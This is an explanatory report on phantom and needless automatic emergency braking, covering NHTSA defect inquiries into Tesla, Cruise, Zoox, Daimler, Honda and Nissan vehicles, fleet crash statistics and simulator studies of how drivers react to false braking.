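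NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (2026), a letter to Daimler's North American truck business, asks for every complaint, crash report, lawsuit and warranty claim that may relate to false braking. For each reported incident, it also asks for the speed before and after braking, how long and how hard the vehicle braked, and which system commanded it. A company that does not answer fully and on time risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

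FreightWaves' *NHTSA probes Freightliner Cascadia automatic emergency braking* notes that a preliminary evaluation rarely leads to a forced recall, and that manufacturers often recall vehicles during one. Cruise and Zoox both did, and NHTSA then closed their cases. NHTSA can also close a case without a recall, as it did with Tesla, but this does not mean it has found the vehicles free of defects, and it reserves the right to act later.

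### Tesla's sudden slowdowns

On June 29, 2026, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closed the inquiry with the most reported incidents, more than four years after it opened. The inquiry covered 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. It concerned braking by adaptive cruise control and the driver-assistance systems Autopilot and FSD, but not by AEB, which is a separate function in these cars and sounds a warning when it brakes.

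After removing duplicates, NHTSA counted about 25,900 incidents. Nearly all were in Tesla's own records, and the agency had received 1,182 complaints directly. Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead in their lane. Many said it happened on sunny days with shadows on the road. NHTSA identified no collisions.

The reported slowdowns ranged from mild to severe. Losing 10 mph over three seconds is mild braking, at 1.5 m/s², but losing 20 mph in one second is 8.9 m/s², as hard as an emergency stop, though the braking ended before the car stopped. Between these, a loss of 15 mph over two seconds is 3.4 m/s², and braking this brief and partial usually leaves the driver behind enough room. The most severe braking leaves much less room. A driver following 20 m back who reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s² would come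 within about a metre of the Tesla. Most drivers who complained had pressed the accelerator to override the braking, which probably shortened many of the slowdowns.

Some of Tesla's data were consistent with a link between unexpected braking and the company's switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. Complaints to NHTSA began to rise that November, reaching 99 by the end of the year and 314 by mid-February 2022. Tesla released software updates meant to reduce the unexpected braking in February and March 2022. Reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026.

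The updates may well have helped, but these figures cannot show by how much. NHTSA found that complaints also rose around the time of news coverage, a Tesla recall and the opening of the inquiry, so fading publicity could explain some of the decline. Some owners could also have stopped using cruise control or stopped complaining. The closing document gives no yearly figures for 2022 and 2023, when any effect of the updates should first have appeared.

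NHTSA closed the case because it found little evidence of danger. The cars had stayed in their lanes, and the slowdowns had not shortened the gap to the vehicle behind enough to cause a crash. Closing the case was reasonable if the agency would have learned of most crashes caused by needless braking. But a driver who runs into a braking Tesla may be blamed for following too closely, and perhaps neither driver would think to report the Tesla's software.

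### Braking for someone behind

In some of the Cruise and Zoox crashes, the software predicted a collision with a person approaching from behind, braked to avoid it and so helped to cause one.

NHTSA opened the Cruise inquiry in December 2022 after three crash reports. In each, a Cruise car braked hard while another road user was quickly approaching from behind, and the two collided. All three cars had a safety driver at the wheel.

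The clearest example of this sequence is a Zoox crash in San Francisco on April 28, 2024, which Zoox describes in the chronology of recall 25E-019. A motorcyclist riding between lanes of traffic came up fast behind a Zoox test vehicle, then crossed behind it from the left side of the lane to the right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard, and the motorcycle hit the vehicle from behind.

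Zoox does not give speeds or distances, but a made-up example shows how braking could turn a close pass into a crash. Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s and the motorcycle is 10 m behind it, travelling at 15 m/s. The rider needs 1.5 seconds to move sideways out of the vehicle's way. If the vehicle keeps its speed, the rider gets clear with 2.5 m to spare.

Now suppose the software underestimates the rider's sideways speed by a third. It calculates that the rider needs 2.25 seconds to get clear but will reach the vehicle's bumper after 2 seconds. The predictor therefore reports a collision, and the planner brakes at 6 m/s². Braking makes the gap shrink much faster, so the motorcycle hits the vehicle after 1.2 seconds, before the rider has moved clear. By then the closing speed has risen from 5 m/s to 12 m/s (43 km/h).

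Braking would have been a mistake even if the prediction had been right. If the rider had been too slow to get clear and the vehicle had kept its speed, the motorcycle would have hit it at 5 m/s. Braking would have made the impact faster, because it increases the closing speed with anything approaching from behind. A planner that brakes for every predicted collision will therefore make some of them worse.

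These errors are also hard to recognise afterwards. The software predicted a collision and a collision followed, so engineers who simply compared predictions with outcomes would count the false danger signal as correct. To find the error, they have to simulate what would have happened without the braking.

Cruise lists three causes of unexpected braking in recall 24E-067. The software could mispredict the path of someone following closely, the sensors could become less precise when that person was very near, and the software could respond to a nonexistent risk ahead, unrelated to the person behind. At close range, a small measurement error is enough to produce a false collision prediction. If a cyclist is riding parallel to the car and 1 m from its side, an error of 0.5 m/s toward the car in the cyclist's measured sideways speed would make the software predict contact in two seconds.

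In an earlier crash, in Las Vegas on April 24, a Zoox test vehicle braked harder than necessary for a cyclist next to it, just as a motorcyclist behind it was accelerating in an apparent attempt to overtake. The motorcyclist ran into the back of the vehicle.

### What NHTSA found and what the companies disputed

NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024) reports that the agency analysed 7,632 cases of hard braking by Cruise cars. The agency selected them by thresholds such as the rate of deceleration, "without regard to the appropriateness of the braking", so they include stops that may have saved a pedestrian. Cruise cars contributed to 10 crashes. Four of these involved a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, and all four caused an injury.

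NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) covers a fleet of 258 vehicles. The agency again examined hard braking, but published only the number of collisions to which Zoox vehicles contributed. All four were with vulnerable road users, and three caused an injury.

The two inquiries together found eight collisions with vulnerable road users, seven of which caused an injury, and six other collisions, none of which did. The harm of needless braking therefore seems to depend heavily on who is behind, though the numbers are small. If a planner's braking threshold is set for a following car, it will be too low when the follower is a motorcyclist.

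Both companies filed recalls but disputed that they were needed. Cruise told NHTSA that its cars very rarely braked unexpectedly, and did so much less often than human drivers. It also presented data showing that software updates had greatly reduced the problem. In July 2024 the agency asked it to file a recall anyway. Cruise did so on August 9, saying that it disagreed with NHTSA's conclusion but wanted to resolve the inquiry. The agency closed the case eleven days later.

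Cruise's comparison with human drivers is relevant because people following a car that brakes hard less often are probably safer overall. But the comparison does not show whether the software had a defect. Software that repeatedly brakes for the same kind of approaching cyclist has a fault that engineers can correct, even if human drivers brake unexpectedly more often for other reasons. NHTSA also collected data from five other operators of automated vehicles, but its closing document does not give their rates, so outsiders cannot check how Cruise compared.

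Cruise identified eight crashes between June 2021 and October 2023 that might be related to the fault, while NHTSA counted ten. Cruise may have used a narrower definition, since its recall concerns only people who suddenly approach from behind.

Zoox argued that neither of its two problems was a defect or an unreasonable risk to safety, because the situations were unlikely and the harm was slight. The injuries in three of four collisions count against the claim that the harm was slight, although NHTSA does not say how serious they were. The two motorcycle crashes happened only four days apart in a small fleet, which is a little surprising if the situations were very unlikely.

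Zoox restricted its vehicles within a day of each crash and said that neither problem had recurred. It updated the software in its test vehicles in July 2024 and in its driverless robotaxis that November. The lack of further crashes is weak evidence that the updates worked. If the situations were as rare as Zoox argued, a few months without a crash would be likely even if the updates had done nothing.

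Both companies filed their recalls after replacing the faulty software, so the date of a software recall is a poor guide to when the danger began or ended. Cruise had stopped using the recalled versions by May 14, 2024, almost three months before it filed. Zoox filed in March 2025, four months after its last update.

### Lorries that brake on an open road

The Daimler inquiry covers about 250,000 Freightliner Cascadia and Western Star 5700 lorries from the 2017 to 2022 model years. NHTSA opened it in May 2023 after 18 complaints that AEB had braked with nothing in the way. The agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis on October 23, 2025 (*Automatic Emergency Braking Errors*, 2025). It had by then reviewed 347 reports, of which 24 involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death. NHTSA says the reports "may relate" to false braking, and it has not established that AEB caused the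 crashes or the death.

Daimler told NHTSA that in the vast majority of cases the false braking was very brief and slowed the lorry by 5 mph. Even if that is accurate, the problem could still be serious, because the crashes may come from the few cases in which the lorry braked longer or harder.

Most of the Daimler lorries had one of three versions of the company's Detroit Assurance system, and all three failed at similar rates. Others of the same model and year had Wabco's OnGuard system and drew significantly fewer claims. If the claims were mainly due to bridges, road signs or drivers who misunderstood AEB, the two systems should have had similar claim rates. The difference suggests that the design of Detroit Assurance contributes to the problem, unless the fleets that chose OnGuard drive on different roads or report problems less readily.

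The case was still open as of NHTSA's latest published documents. The agency sent Daimler sixteen detailed questions on April 27, 2026. A month later, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA25006-01* (2026) extended the deadline for seven of them to July 13. Those seven cover topics including how the system handles false targets, what Daimler did during development to prevent false braking, and what the company thinks the cause is.

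### Honda and Nissan

NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2022) opened an inquiry into the Honda CR-V and Accord with 278 complaints and six alleged crashes. When the agency upgraded the case in April 2024, it covered about 3 million vehicles and 2,876 reports, with 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents, according to CBT News' *NHTSA investigates over 3 million Honda vehicles after 47 crashes reported*. There were about twice as many injury incidents as crashes, so many people must have reported being hurt by the braking itself.

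Honda suggested that some customers had not understood the system and its limits, but NHTSA noted that many owners said dealers could not reproduce the braking or told them it was normal. Both accounts could be true of different cars. A dealer is unlikely to reproduce a fault that depends on a particular bridge or angle of the sun, and some of the braking may have been a correct response to a hazard the driver had already noticed.

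In April 2026 a jury found for Honda in a class action over the same models. Honda had argued that an imperfect system is not necessarily defective and that the owner's manual warned of its limits, according to the Miami Herald's *Honda Wins 8-Year Phantom Braking Lawsuit Covering CR-V and Accord*. The verdict decided a consumer lawsuit in certain states and does not bind NHTSA. GearCrushers' *Honda sued over phantom braking in CR-V and Accord* reports that the agency's inquiry was still open that spring.

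Three months after the verdict, Honda offered new software for 2017 to 2019 CR-Vs and 2018 to 2020 Accords. Honda's *Product Update* (2026), a bulletin for technicians dated July 24, explained that "software programming issues" could cause unexpected deceleration. A week later, Honda replaced the bulletin with one that left out this explanation and described the update as a way to "enhance driver experience". The new bulletin still states that the software changes the timing and amount of deceleration. Honda issued the software as a product update, not a safety recall.

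A second Honda inquiry covers 295,125 Insight and Passport vehicles. NHTSA upgraded it in January 2025 based on 475 reports, three of which alleged a crash (*Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, 2025).

Before NHTSA opened an inquiry, Nissan had identified some of the places where its cars braked needlessly. Nissan's *2017-2018 Rogue and Rogue Sport Automatic Emergency Braking (AEB) Update Notification Letter* (2019) names certain railroad crossings and metal overpasses, which is consistent with the fact that harmless metal can produce strong radar echoes. The Center for Auto Safety objected that Nissan was treating the fix for a safety problem as a performance update and offering it only while the basic warranty lasted.

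NHTSA granted the group's petition that September (*False Automatic Emergency Braking*, 2019). The inquiry covered 553,860 Rogues, with 843 complaints, 14 alleged crashes and five alleged minor injuries, such as whiplash and bruising. Two weeks earlier, Nissan had widened the offer of new radar and braking software to cars that had not yet received it (*Automatic Emergency Braking (AEB) Voluntary Service Campaign*, 2019). An undated list of the agency's investigations shows the case as pending.

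### Crashes per report

The number of crashes in each inquiry divided by the number of reports is not a reliable estimate of the chance that needless braking causes a crash. This ratio is 0.13 percent for Cruise (10 crashes in 7,632 hard brakings) and 6.9 percent for Daimler (24 crashes in 347 reports), about 53 times as high.

Tesla counted no crashes in 25,900 incidents, but the chance of a crash per incident could still be as high as about 0.012 percent, or one in 8,600, at 95 percent confidence. This upper bound comes from the formula used for false alarms after a series of clean test runs, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), where n is now the number of incidents. When n is large, the formula gives about 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

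That bound assumes that any crash would have appeared in the data and that the incidents were independent. If NHTSA and Tesla would have learned of only half of the crashes, the bound doubles to 0.023 percent. The incidents may also have come from far fewer cars. The agency's summary table lists 3,547 unique vehicle identification numbers, about one for every seven incidents. If the incidents in one car all happen on the same stretch of road with the same careful driver, they provide little more evidence than a single incident would. Counting cars instead of incidents raises the bound to 0.085 percent.

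| Inquiry | What the total counts | Total | Crashes | Crashes per report | Crashes per 100,000 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Unexpected slowdowns | 25,900 | 0 | 0 (up to 0.012%) | 0 |
| Cruise | Hard brakings, needless or not | 7,632 | 10 | 0.13% | 838 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | Vehicles with a report | 475 | 3 | 0.6% | 1.0 |
| Honda CR-V and Accord | Vehicles with a report | 2,876 | 47 | 1.6% | 1.6 |
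| Nissan Rogue | Vehicles with a complaint | 843 | 14 | 1.7% | 2.5 |
| Daimler | Vehicles with a report | 347 | 24 | 6.9% | 9.6 |
| Zoox | Collisions only | 4 | 4 | 100% | 1,550 |

The last two columns rank the makers differently. Daimler has about 53 times as many crashes per report as Cruise, but Cruise has about 87 times as many per vehicle. Neither column compares the makers fairly. Robotaxis probably spend far more time in city traffic than private cars, and their operators have to report crashes that a lorry driver might never mention. Zoox's figure is 100 percent only because NHTSA published no total for its hard brakings.

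The totals also count different things. Cruise's software recorded every hard-braking event, including the justified ones. If only a tenth of them were needless and all ten crashes came from that tenth, the crash rate for needless braking would be 1.3 percent instead of 0.13. Tesla's total consists of slowdowns under cruise control, many of them too gentle to count as hard braking. Daimler's total includes each lorry once, however often it braked needlessly.

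Owners' reports are also biased, because people are much more likely to complain after a crash. Suppose a model of lorry brakes needlessly 10,000 times and crashes as a result 10 times, a true rate of 0.1 percent. If every driver who crashes files a report but only one in 100 of the others does, NHTSA receives 10 reports with a crash and about 100 without, so the rate appears to be 9 percent. With the same reporting habits, Daimler's 6.9 percent would correspond to a true rate of 0.07 percent, about half of Cruise's figure.

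Publicity has the opposite effect, because news coverage encourages drivers to report slowdowns they would otherwise have forgotten. This adds reports without crashes, which makes each braking event look safer. Tesla's inquiry was widely covered, so its low rate of crashes per report may be partly due to publicity.

Even perfect counts would not measure harm, because the same braking does more harm in some vehicles than in others. When two vehicles stay together after an impact, the lighter one changes speed more. If a 2-tonne car runs into another 2-tonne car at a relative speed of 12 m/s, each changes speed by 6 m/s. If it runs into a 30-tonne lorry instead, the car changes speed by about 11 m/s. The circumstances of the braking also differed. Teslas slowed on highways, usually without stopping, while the Cruise and Zoox vehicles often had a cyclist or motorcyclist close behind.

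A fair comparison would require the number of needless brakings per kilometre, how hard and how long each vehicle braked, and how close the vehicle behind was. NHTSA asked Daimler for much of this, including the maximum deceleration and duration of each braking that the lorry recorded. It also asked about traffic conditions, but not specifically about the distance to the vehicle behind.

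## Crash statistics from large fleets

Researchers can use statistics from millions of vehicles to compare the crashes of cars with and without automatic braking. These comparisons help estimate whether the system prevents more collisions than it causes, which defect investigations cannot show because they start from complaints and crashes. The statistics measure how often cars hit the vehicle ahead much better than how often needless braking gets a car hit from behind.

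### Cars with and without automatic braking

The largest comparison comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which NHTSA and eleven carmakers share data for the non-profit MITRE to analyse. The partnership's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) covers 98 million vehicles. MITRE used identification numbers to match the vehicles with police reports of 21.2 million crashes in 16 states.

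PARTS did not use mileage for each car. It used a method called quasi-induced exposure, which assumes that the number of times other vehicles strike a car from behind depends on how much the car is driven and not on whether it has AEB. Struck cars can then stand in for mileage:

odds ratio = (striking ÷ struck, with AEB) ÷ (striking ÷ struck, without AEB)

The cars with AEB struck another vehicle 115,248 times and were struck 364,432 times, a ratio of 0.32. For cars without AEB the figures were 467,649 and 618,350, a ratio of 0.76. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives 0.42, or 58 percent fewer striking crashes before adjusting for other factors. Cars with AEB tend to be newer, and newer cars crash less for other reasons. After adjusting for model year, the driver's age, weather and other factors, PARTS put the reduction at 49 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 48 to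 50 percent. The reduction rose from 46 percent in model years 2015 to 2017 to 52 percent in 2021 to 2023.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers, has found reductions of a similar size. The table adds results from IIHS's *Better detection of large trucks, motorcycles would improve front crash prevention* (2023) and from two 2025 studies, one by PARTS and one by IIHS, that *Cross-vehicle injury spillovers of ADAS functions* (Anowar, Abdel-Aty and colleagues, 2026) summarises.

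| Crashes in which the equipped car hits someone | Source | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| All front-to-rear | PARTS | 49% |
| Front-to-rear, moderate or worse injury | PARTS | 55% |
| Front-to-rear, serious or fatal injury | PARTS | 42% |
| Rear-end at traffic lights | IIHS | 36% |
| Rear-end, into a passenger vehicle | IIHS | 53% |
| Rear-end, into a motorcycle | IIHS | 41% |
| Rear-end, into a medium or heavy lorry | IIHS | 38% |
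| Into a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | PARTS | 9% |

The pedestrian result is much weaker, with a confidence interval of 3 to 14 percent, and PARTS found no statistically significant improvement in newer models. This fits the Munich simulation, in which the emergency brake rarely missed a vehicle ahead but often missed a crossing target. IIHS's *Study shows front crash prevention works for large trucks too* reports that these systems also help when fitted to lorries.

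All these studies record whether a car had AEB, not whether the driver had left it on, so they underestimate how effective AEB is when it is on. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) found that equipped cars were over-represented in striking crashes on bends and on wintry roads, and among older drivers, which may indicate where AEB works less well.

### Do cars with AEB get hit from behind more often?

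If needless braking causes collisions, other vehicles should run into the back of equipped cars more often. PARTS's method cannot detect this, because it uses those crashes instead of mileage to measure how much the cars are driven. An increase would make AEB look more effective. If AEB did nothing to stop a car hitting the vehicle ahead but doubled its chance of being hit from behind, the odds ratio would be 0.5, and AEB would appear to prevent half of all crashes in which a car hits the vehicle ahead.

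An earlier study rules out anything so extreme. IIHS's *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes* (2016) reports that cars with AEB rear-ended others 50 percent less often, and cars with only a collision warning 27 percent less often. It compared crash rates directly instead of using struck cars as a substitute for mileage.

In the published version, from 2017, Jessica Cicchino of IIHS also counted how often the cars were hit from behind. The rate was 20 percent higher for cars with both a warning and AEB than for the same models without them, and 13 percent lower for cars with only a warning. This difference suggests that the automatic braking itself raised the risk, although the buyers of the two systems may also have driven differently. It does not show that the braking was needless, since a car that stops just short of a real obstacle can still be hit from behind.

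We can use PARTS's result to calculate how large such an increase would have to be to cancel the benefit. An odds ratio of 0.51 means that

relative rate of striking = 0.51 × relative rate of being struck

where both rates are relative to cars without AEB. The table assumes that a car without AEB strikes others as often as it is struck.

| Increase in being struck | Reduction in striking | Reduction in all rear-end involvements |
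|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 24% |
| 10% | 44% | 17% |
| 20% | 39% | 9% |
| 32% | 33% | About 0 |

AEB therefore prevents more rear-end collisions than it causes as long as it raises a car's risk of being struck from behind by less than about a third. Cicchino's figure is below that, but it comes from early systems, and newer ones may do better or worse. The calculation also treats every collision as equally harmful.

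A smaller bias could erase the pedestrian result. The entire 9 percent reduction would disappear if the equipped cars were struck from behind 10 percent more often than the comparison cars. The real difference is probably smaller, because some comparison cars also had ordinary AEB.

Anowar and colleagues at the University of Central Florida studied 2,273 rear-end crashes from Texas police reports, using the equipment on both vehicles to estimate each driver's chance of injury. They found no association between either driver's injuries and collision warning or AEB on either vehicle, so there is no sign that cars with AEB suffer worse impacts from behind. Because the sample includes only crashes, it cannot show whether cars with AEB are struck more often.

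### Robotaxis and human drivers

Robotaxi crash rates are usually compared with those of human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's published comparison covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had more than five times as many injury crashes over the same distance. The method follows *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a journal paper by the company's researchers.

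| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Front-to-rear crashes stand out. They make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of those expected with human drivers.

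Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) separate striking from being struck, which Waymo's table does not, in *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study of about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. They read the crash narratives and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to the police. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68 percent lower than that of human drivers. Its cars rear-ended another vehicle 91 percent less often (two crashes) and were rear-ended 40 percent less often (13 crashes). The 40 percent figure is uncertain, because its confidence interval runs from 65 percent fewer to 3 percent more.

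Waymo's newer figures suggest a smaller difference. A two-car rear-end collision has one striking and one struck vehicle, so human-driven cars would have been struck in about half of the 169 expected crashes, or 85. In the IIHS study, Waymo's car was struck in 13 of 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes. If the same proportion applies to the 88 injury crashes, Waymo's cars were struck in about 76 of them, about 10 percent fewer than the expected 85.

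Even that depends on how many human crashes go unreported. Waymo raised its human benchmark to account for the 32 percent of injury crashes that, by a national estimate, are never reported to police. Without this adjustment, the expected number of struck vehicles would be about 57, and Waymo's 76 would be a third higher. Some adjustment is clearly right, because robotaxi companies have to report far more minor crashes than most drivers do, but a national average may not fit rear-end crashes in five urban areas. Waymo doesn't adjust the benchmark for crashes in which an airbag deployed, and for those the same rough calculation gives about 29 struck vehicles for both Waymo and human drivers.

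There is therefore strong evidence that Waymo's cars seldom run into the vehicle ahead, but not enough to tell whether they are hit from behind more or less often than human-driven cars.

### Standing still, slowing down or braking hard

In most rear-end crashes involving automated vehicles, the automated vehicle is the one struck from behind. This was the usual pattern in California's reports from 2014 to 2017, and *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (2025) again found that rear-end crashes were frequent in 322 California reports. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, an NHTSA analysis by Wiacek (2026), found that the automated vehicle was the one struck in 97 percent of 446 rear-end crashes in federal reports from July 2021 to June 2025.

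| Movement before impact | No safety driver | Safety driver on board |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 78% | 68% |
| Moving at a lower, constant speed | 13% | 15% |
| Decelerating | 9% | 17% |

Braking may have played a part in more than 9 to 17 percent of these crashes, because "stopped" can describe a robotaxi that braked for a phantom obstacle a moment earlier as well as one that had been waiting at a red light for ten seconds. Only the second can be ruled out as having caused a crash by braking needlessly. Suppose a robotaxi travelling at 11 m/s (40 km/h) brakes at 8 m/s² for no reason, with another car 15 m behind. It stops in 1.4 seconds. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, brakes equally hard and hits it at about 5 m/s. The robotaxi was already stationary when the driver behind began to brake, so it would count as stopped at the moment of impact.

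The other categories are also hard to interpret. A vehicle that slows gently for a red light counts as decelerating, just like one that brakes hard for a shadow. To tell such cases apart, researchers would need the deceleration, the time since the stop and the reason for it.

Teoh and colleagues examined 53 front-to-rear crashes involving automated vehicles from several companies. The automated vehicle struck the other vehicle in only three, but they judged it to be the main contributor, or possibly so, in seven. In at least four of the remaining 50 crashes, therefore, the automated vehicle may have been mainly responsible even though it was not the striking vehicle. Abrupt braking is an obvious possible cause, but they do not give the reasons for their judgements.

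The true number may be higher, because the companies write the narratives. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to code federal reports and compared its answers with the recorded points of contact. Those points indicated that the automated vehicle had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model's coding of the narratives matched in only seven. Its answers tended to follow the operator's account, even though it was instructed to use only the geometry.

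Jang used the contact points to estimate that automated vehicles in the more serious rear-end crashes struck others about an eighth as often as they were struck. For human drivers the two numbers are equal. Jang notes that abrupt braking could exaggerate this difference by causing more automated vehicles to be struck. To check, Jang compared how often vehicles in rear-end crashes were stationary at impact, found 52 percent for automated vehicles and 65 percent for human-driven ones, and concluded that the data do not show this bias. The check is weak, though, because a vehicle hit while still braking is not stationary, so frequent hard braking could also explain the lower percentage for automated vehicles.

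### What the crash counts leave out

Robotaxis and human drivers use different roads. In the IIHS study, 48 percent of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of the human drivers' crashes. Low speeds make injuries less likely, but frequent stops on busy streets give other drivers more chances to hit a car from behind. Waymo removes some of the difference by weighting its human benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but it cannot yet adjust for time of day.

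About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crash sample were empty, and when another vehicle hits an empty car from behind, only the people in the other vehicle can be hurt. Among the more serious crashes, Jang found a reported injury in 14 percent of those with an empty automated vehicle and 44 percent of those with an occupied one. Injury counts may therefore make needless braking look less dangerous than it would be with passengers on board. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag deploys, a measure that does not depend on whether the car is occupied, have fallen by a similar amount overall. For front-to-rear crashes with an airbag deployment, the reduction is 41 percent.

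Insurance claims don't fully avoid these problems. Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re in which Waymo's cars had 76 percent fewer property damage claims over 3.8 million miles, but liability claims depend on who was at fault, and in a rear-end crash that is usually the driver behind. If a robotaxi brakes for nothing and a car runs into it, the claim will often go to the other driver's insurer.

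Crash statistics also omit needless braking that ends harmlessly. Suppose two fleets each have ten rear-end crashes, one after braking needlessly 1,000 times and the other after doing so 100,000 times. Their crash records look the same, but the second fleet would be in much greater danger if it moved to roads where drivers follow more closely.

The best data come from Waymo, which publishes its driverless mileage. Other operators publish little or none, so outsiders cannot calculate comparable crash rates for Cruise and Zoox, whose braking NHTSA investigated.

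### Good totals and correctable faults

AEB can prevent far more collisions than it causes across a fleet, even if some of the cars have a dangerous fault. Suppose that without AEB, a million cars would strike another vehicle 10,000 times a year and be struck 10,000 times. AEB halves the first number, but a software fault in one model, which makes up 2 percent of the fleet, causes 50 extra collisions from behind. The fleet still has 4,950 fewer collisions overall, but cars of that model are struck 250 times instead of 200, an increase of 25 percent.

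PARTS's method would not reveal the fault. It would estimate a reduction of 50.2 percent instead of 50, because it would treat the extra struck cars as a sign of extra mileage. PARTS also publishes only combined results to keep manufacturers anonymous, so a problem in one model is not visible in the average.

To decide whether the fault is worth correcting, engineers should compare the system with a fault-free version, not with a car that has no AEB. If new software removes the 50 collisions and still prevents the other 5,000, the old software's net benefit is no reason to keep it.

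The average human crash rate is also a modest standard for a robotaxi. Teoh and colleagues note that it includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers, and that a lower crash rate does not by itself make a vehicle safe. Crash comparisons can miss some faults entirely. Waymo's closed-lane fault did not affect the company's published crash reductions, because it led to no reported collisions and the company's comparison covers only surface streets.

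## Studies of drivers who meet false alarms or sudden braking

Researchers use driving simulators, surveys and interviews, and occasionally check the settings of real cars, to study how people react to false alarms or sudden braking and whether false alarms lead drivers to switch the system off. Crash statistics can show that a car was hit from behind, but not how the people involved reacted or whether earlier false alarms had affected the driver's use of the system.

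### Pressing the accelerator in time

A driver can usually cancel needless braking by pressing the accelerator. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (Paula, Bauder and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people do so. In a simulator in Ingolstadt, Germany, 32 people aged 24 to 46 travelled along a country road in a car that steered itself and controlled its own speed, up to 100 km/h. When a vehicle ahead moved into a left-turn lane, the software wrongly classified it as a stationary obstacle in the car's path, sounded a warning and braked at about 5 m/s² while a lorry followed.

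| Reaction before the car stopped | Drivers |
|---|---|
| Pressed the accelerator | 7 |
| Put a foot on the accelerator but did not press it | 9 |
| Pressed the brake | 7 |
| Did not move the right foot | 9 |

Even the seven drivers who cancelled the braking took an average of 0.82 seconds to move their foot and another 1.09 seconds to press the pedal, and five of them hesitated on the way. Overriding therefore shortened the slowdown but did not prevent it. In 1.9 seconds, a car braking at 5 m/s² from 100 km/h slows to about 66 km/h, and a follower who has not yet reacted gets 9 m closer.

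Sixteen of the 32 drivers had experience with driver assistance and had also read instructions on how to override the brake. Two of them pressed the accelerator, compared with five of the other 16. The difference may be due to chance, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of experience from that of the instructions because the same drivers had both. Still, the result suggests that a paragraph in the owner's manual is poor protection. Pressing the accelerator when an alarm sounds is the opposite of what drivers have practised for years.

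Most of the Tesla owners who complained to NHTSA had pressed the accelerator, but this does not contradict the experiment. Many had probably experienced the problem before, and cruise control had braked the car without a collision alarm to suggest that something was in the way.

A driver who fails to override the braking may also need longer to get moving again. According to Bundeswehr University Munich's *ADAS Automatic Emergency Brake System*, designers have built emergency brakes that make the driver move a foot from the accelerator to the brake and back before the car restarts.

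### Responding to the next alarm

People may respond less readily to a system that has misled them. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver* summarises conflicting results from simulator experiments on collision warnings. In some, drivers complied less with systems that gave more false alarms, or reacted more slowly in a real emergency. In others, drivers complied at similar rates regardless of how often false alarms occurred. One experiment found an advantage in false alarms, because drivers who had learned to ignore an unreliable system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

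The last result makes sense because false alarms give drivers reason to doubt the system's warnings, while missed hazards give them reason to doubt that the road is safe when there is no warning. A driver who ignores the warnings but watches the road carefully may be safer than one who looks away and expects a warning in time.

In the paper's own hazard-detection experiment, participants ignored warning sounds that included both false alarms and misses, whether the sounds' reliability was high or low. If people start ignoring warnings at a fairly modest error rate, making a bad system somewhat better may not get them to heed its warnings again.

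False warnings seem to cause little abrupt braking by drivers. *Influences of Vehicle Communication on Human Driving Reactions* reports a simulator experiment in which more than two thirds of drivers released the accelerator after a false warning, but only about 6 percent braked.

We can't apply these findings directly to AEB, because a driver can ignore a warning by doing nothing, but AEB brakes even if the driver does nothing. So distrust can make AEB less effective only if the driver overrides it or has already switched it off.

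### How many drivers switch it off

Surveys give very different answers. The British consumer group Which? questioned car owners in January 2025. Carscoops' *One In Five Drivers Switches Off The Safety Tech* (2026) reports a British survey from summer 2026, commissioned by a dealership group, and Suncorp's *New AAMI Crash Index research shows one in five drivers disabled their* (2025) reports an Australian one. All three surveys record what drivers say they do, but Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2024), in *Drivers’ use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, recorded the settings of cars that owners had left for servicing at dealerships near Washington, DC.

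| Source | Sample | AEB switched off | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which? | 1,561 UK car owners | 34%, at least some of the time | Stated |
| Carscoops | 1,350 UK motorists | 21% | Stated |
| Suncorp | 2,007 Australian drivers | About 3% | Stated |
| Cox and colleagues | 293 cars in the US | 7% | Observed |

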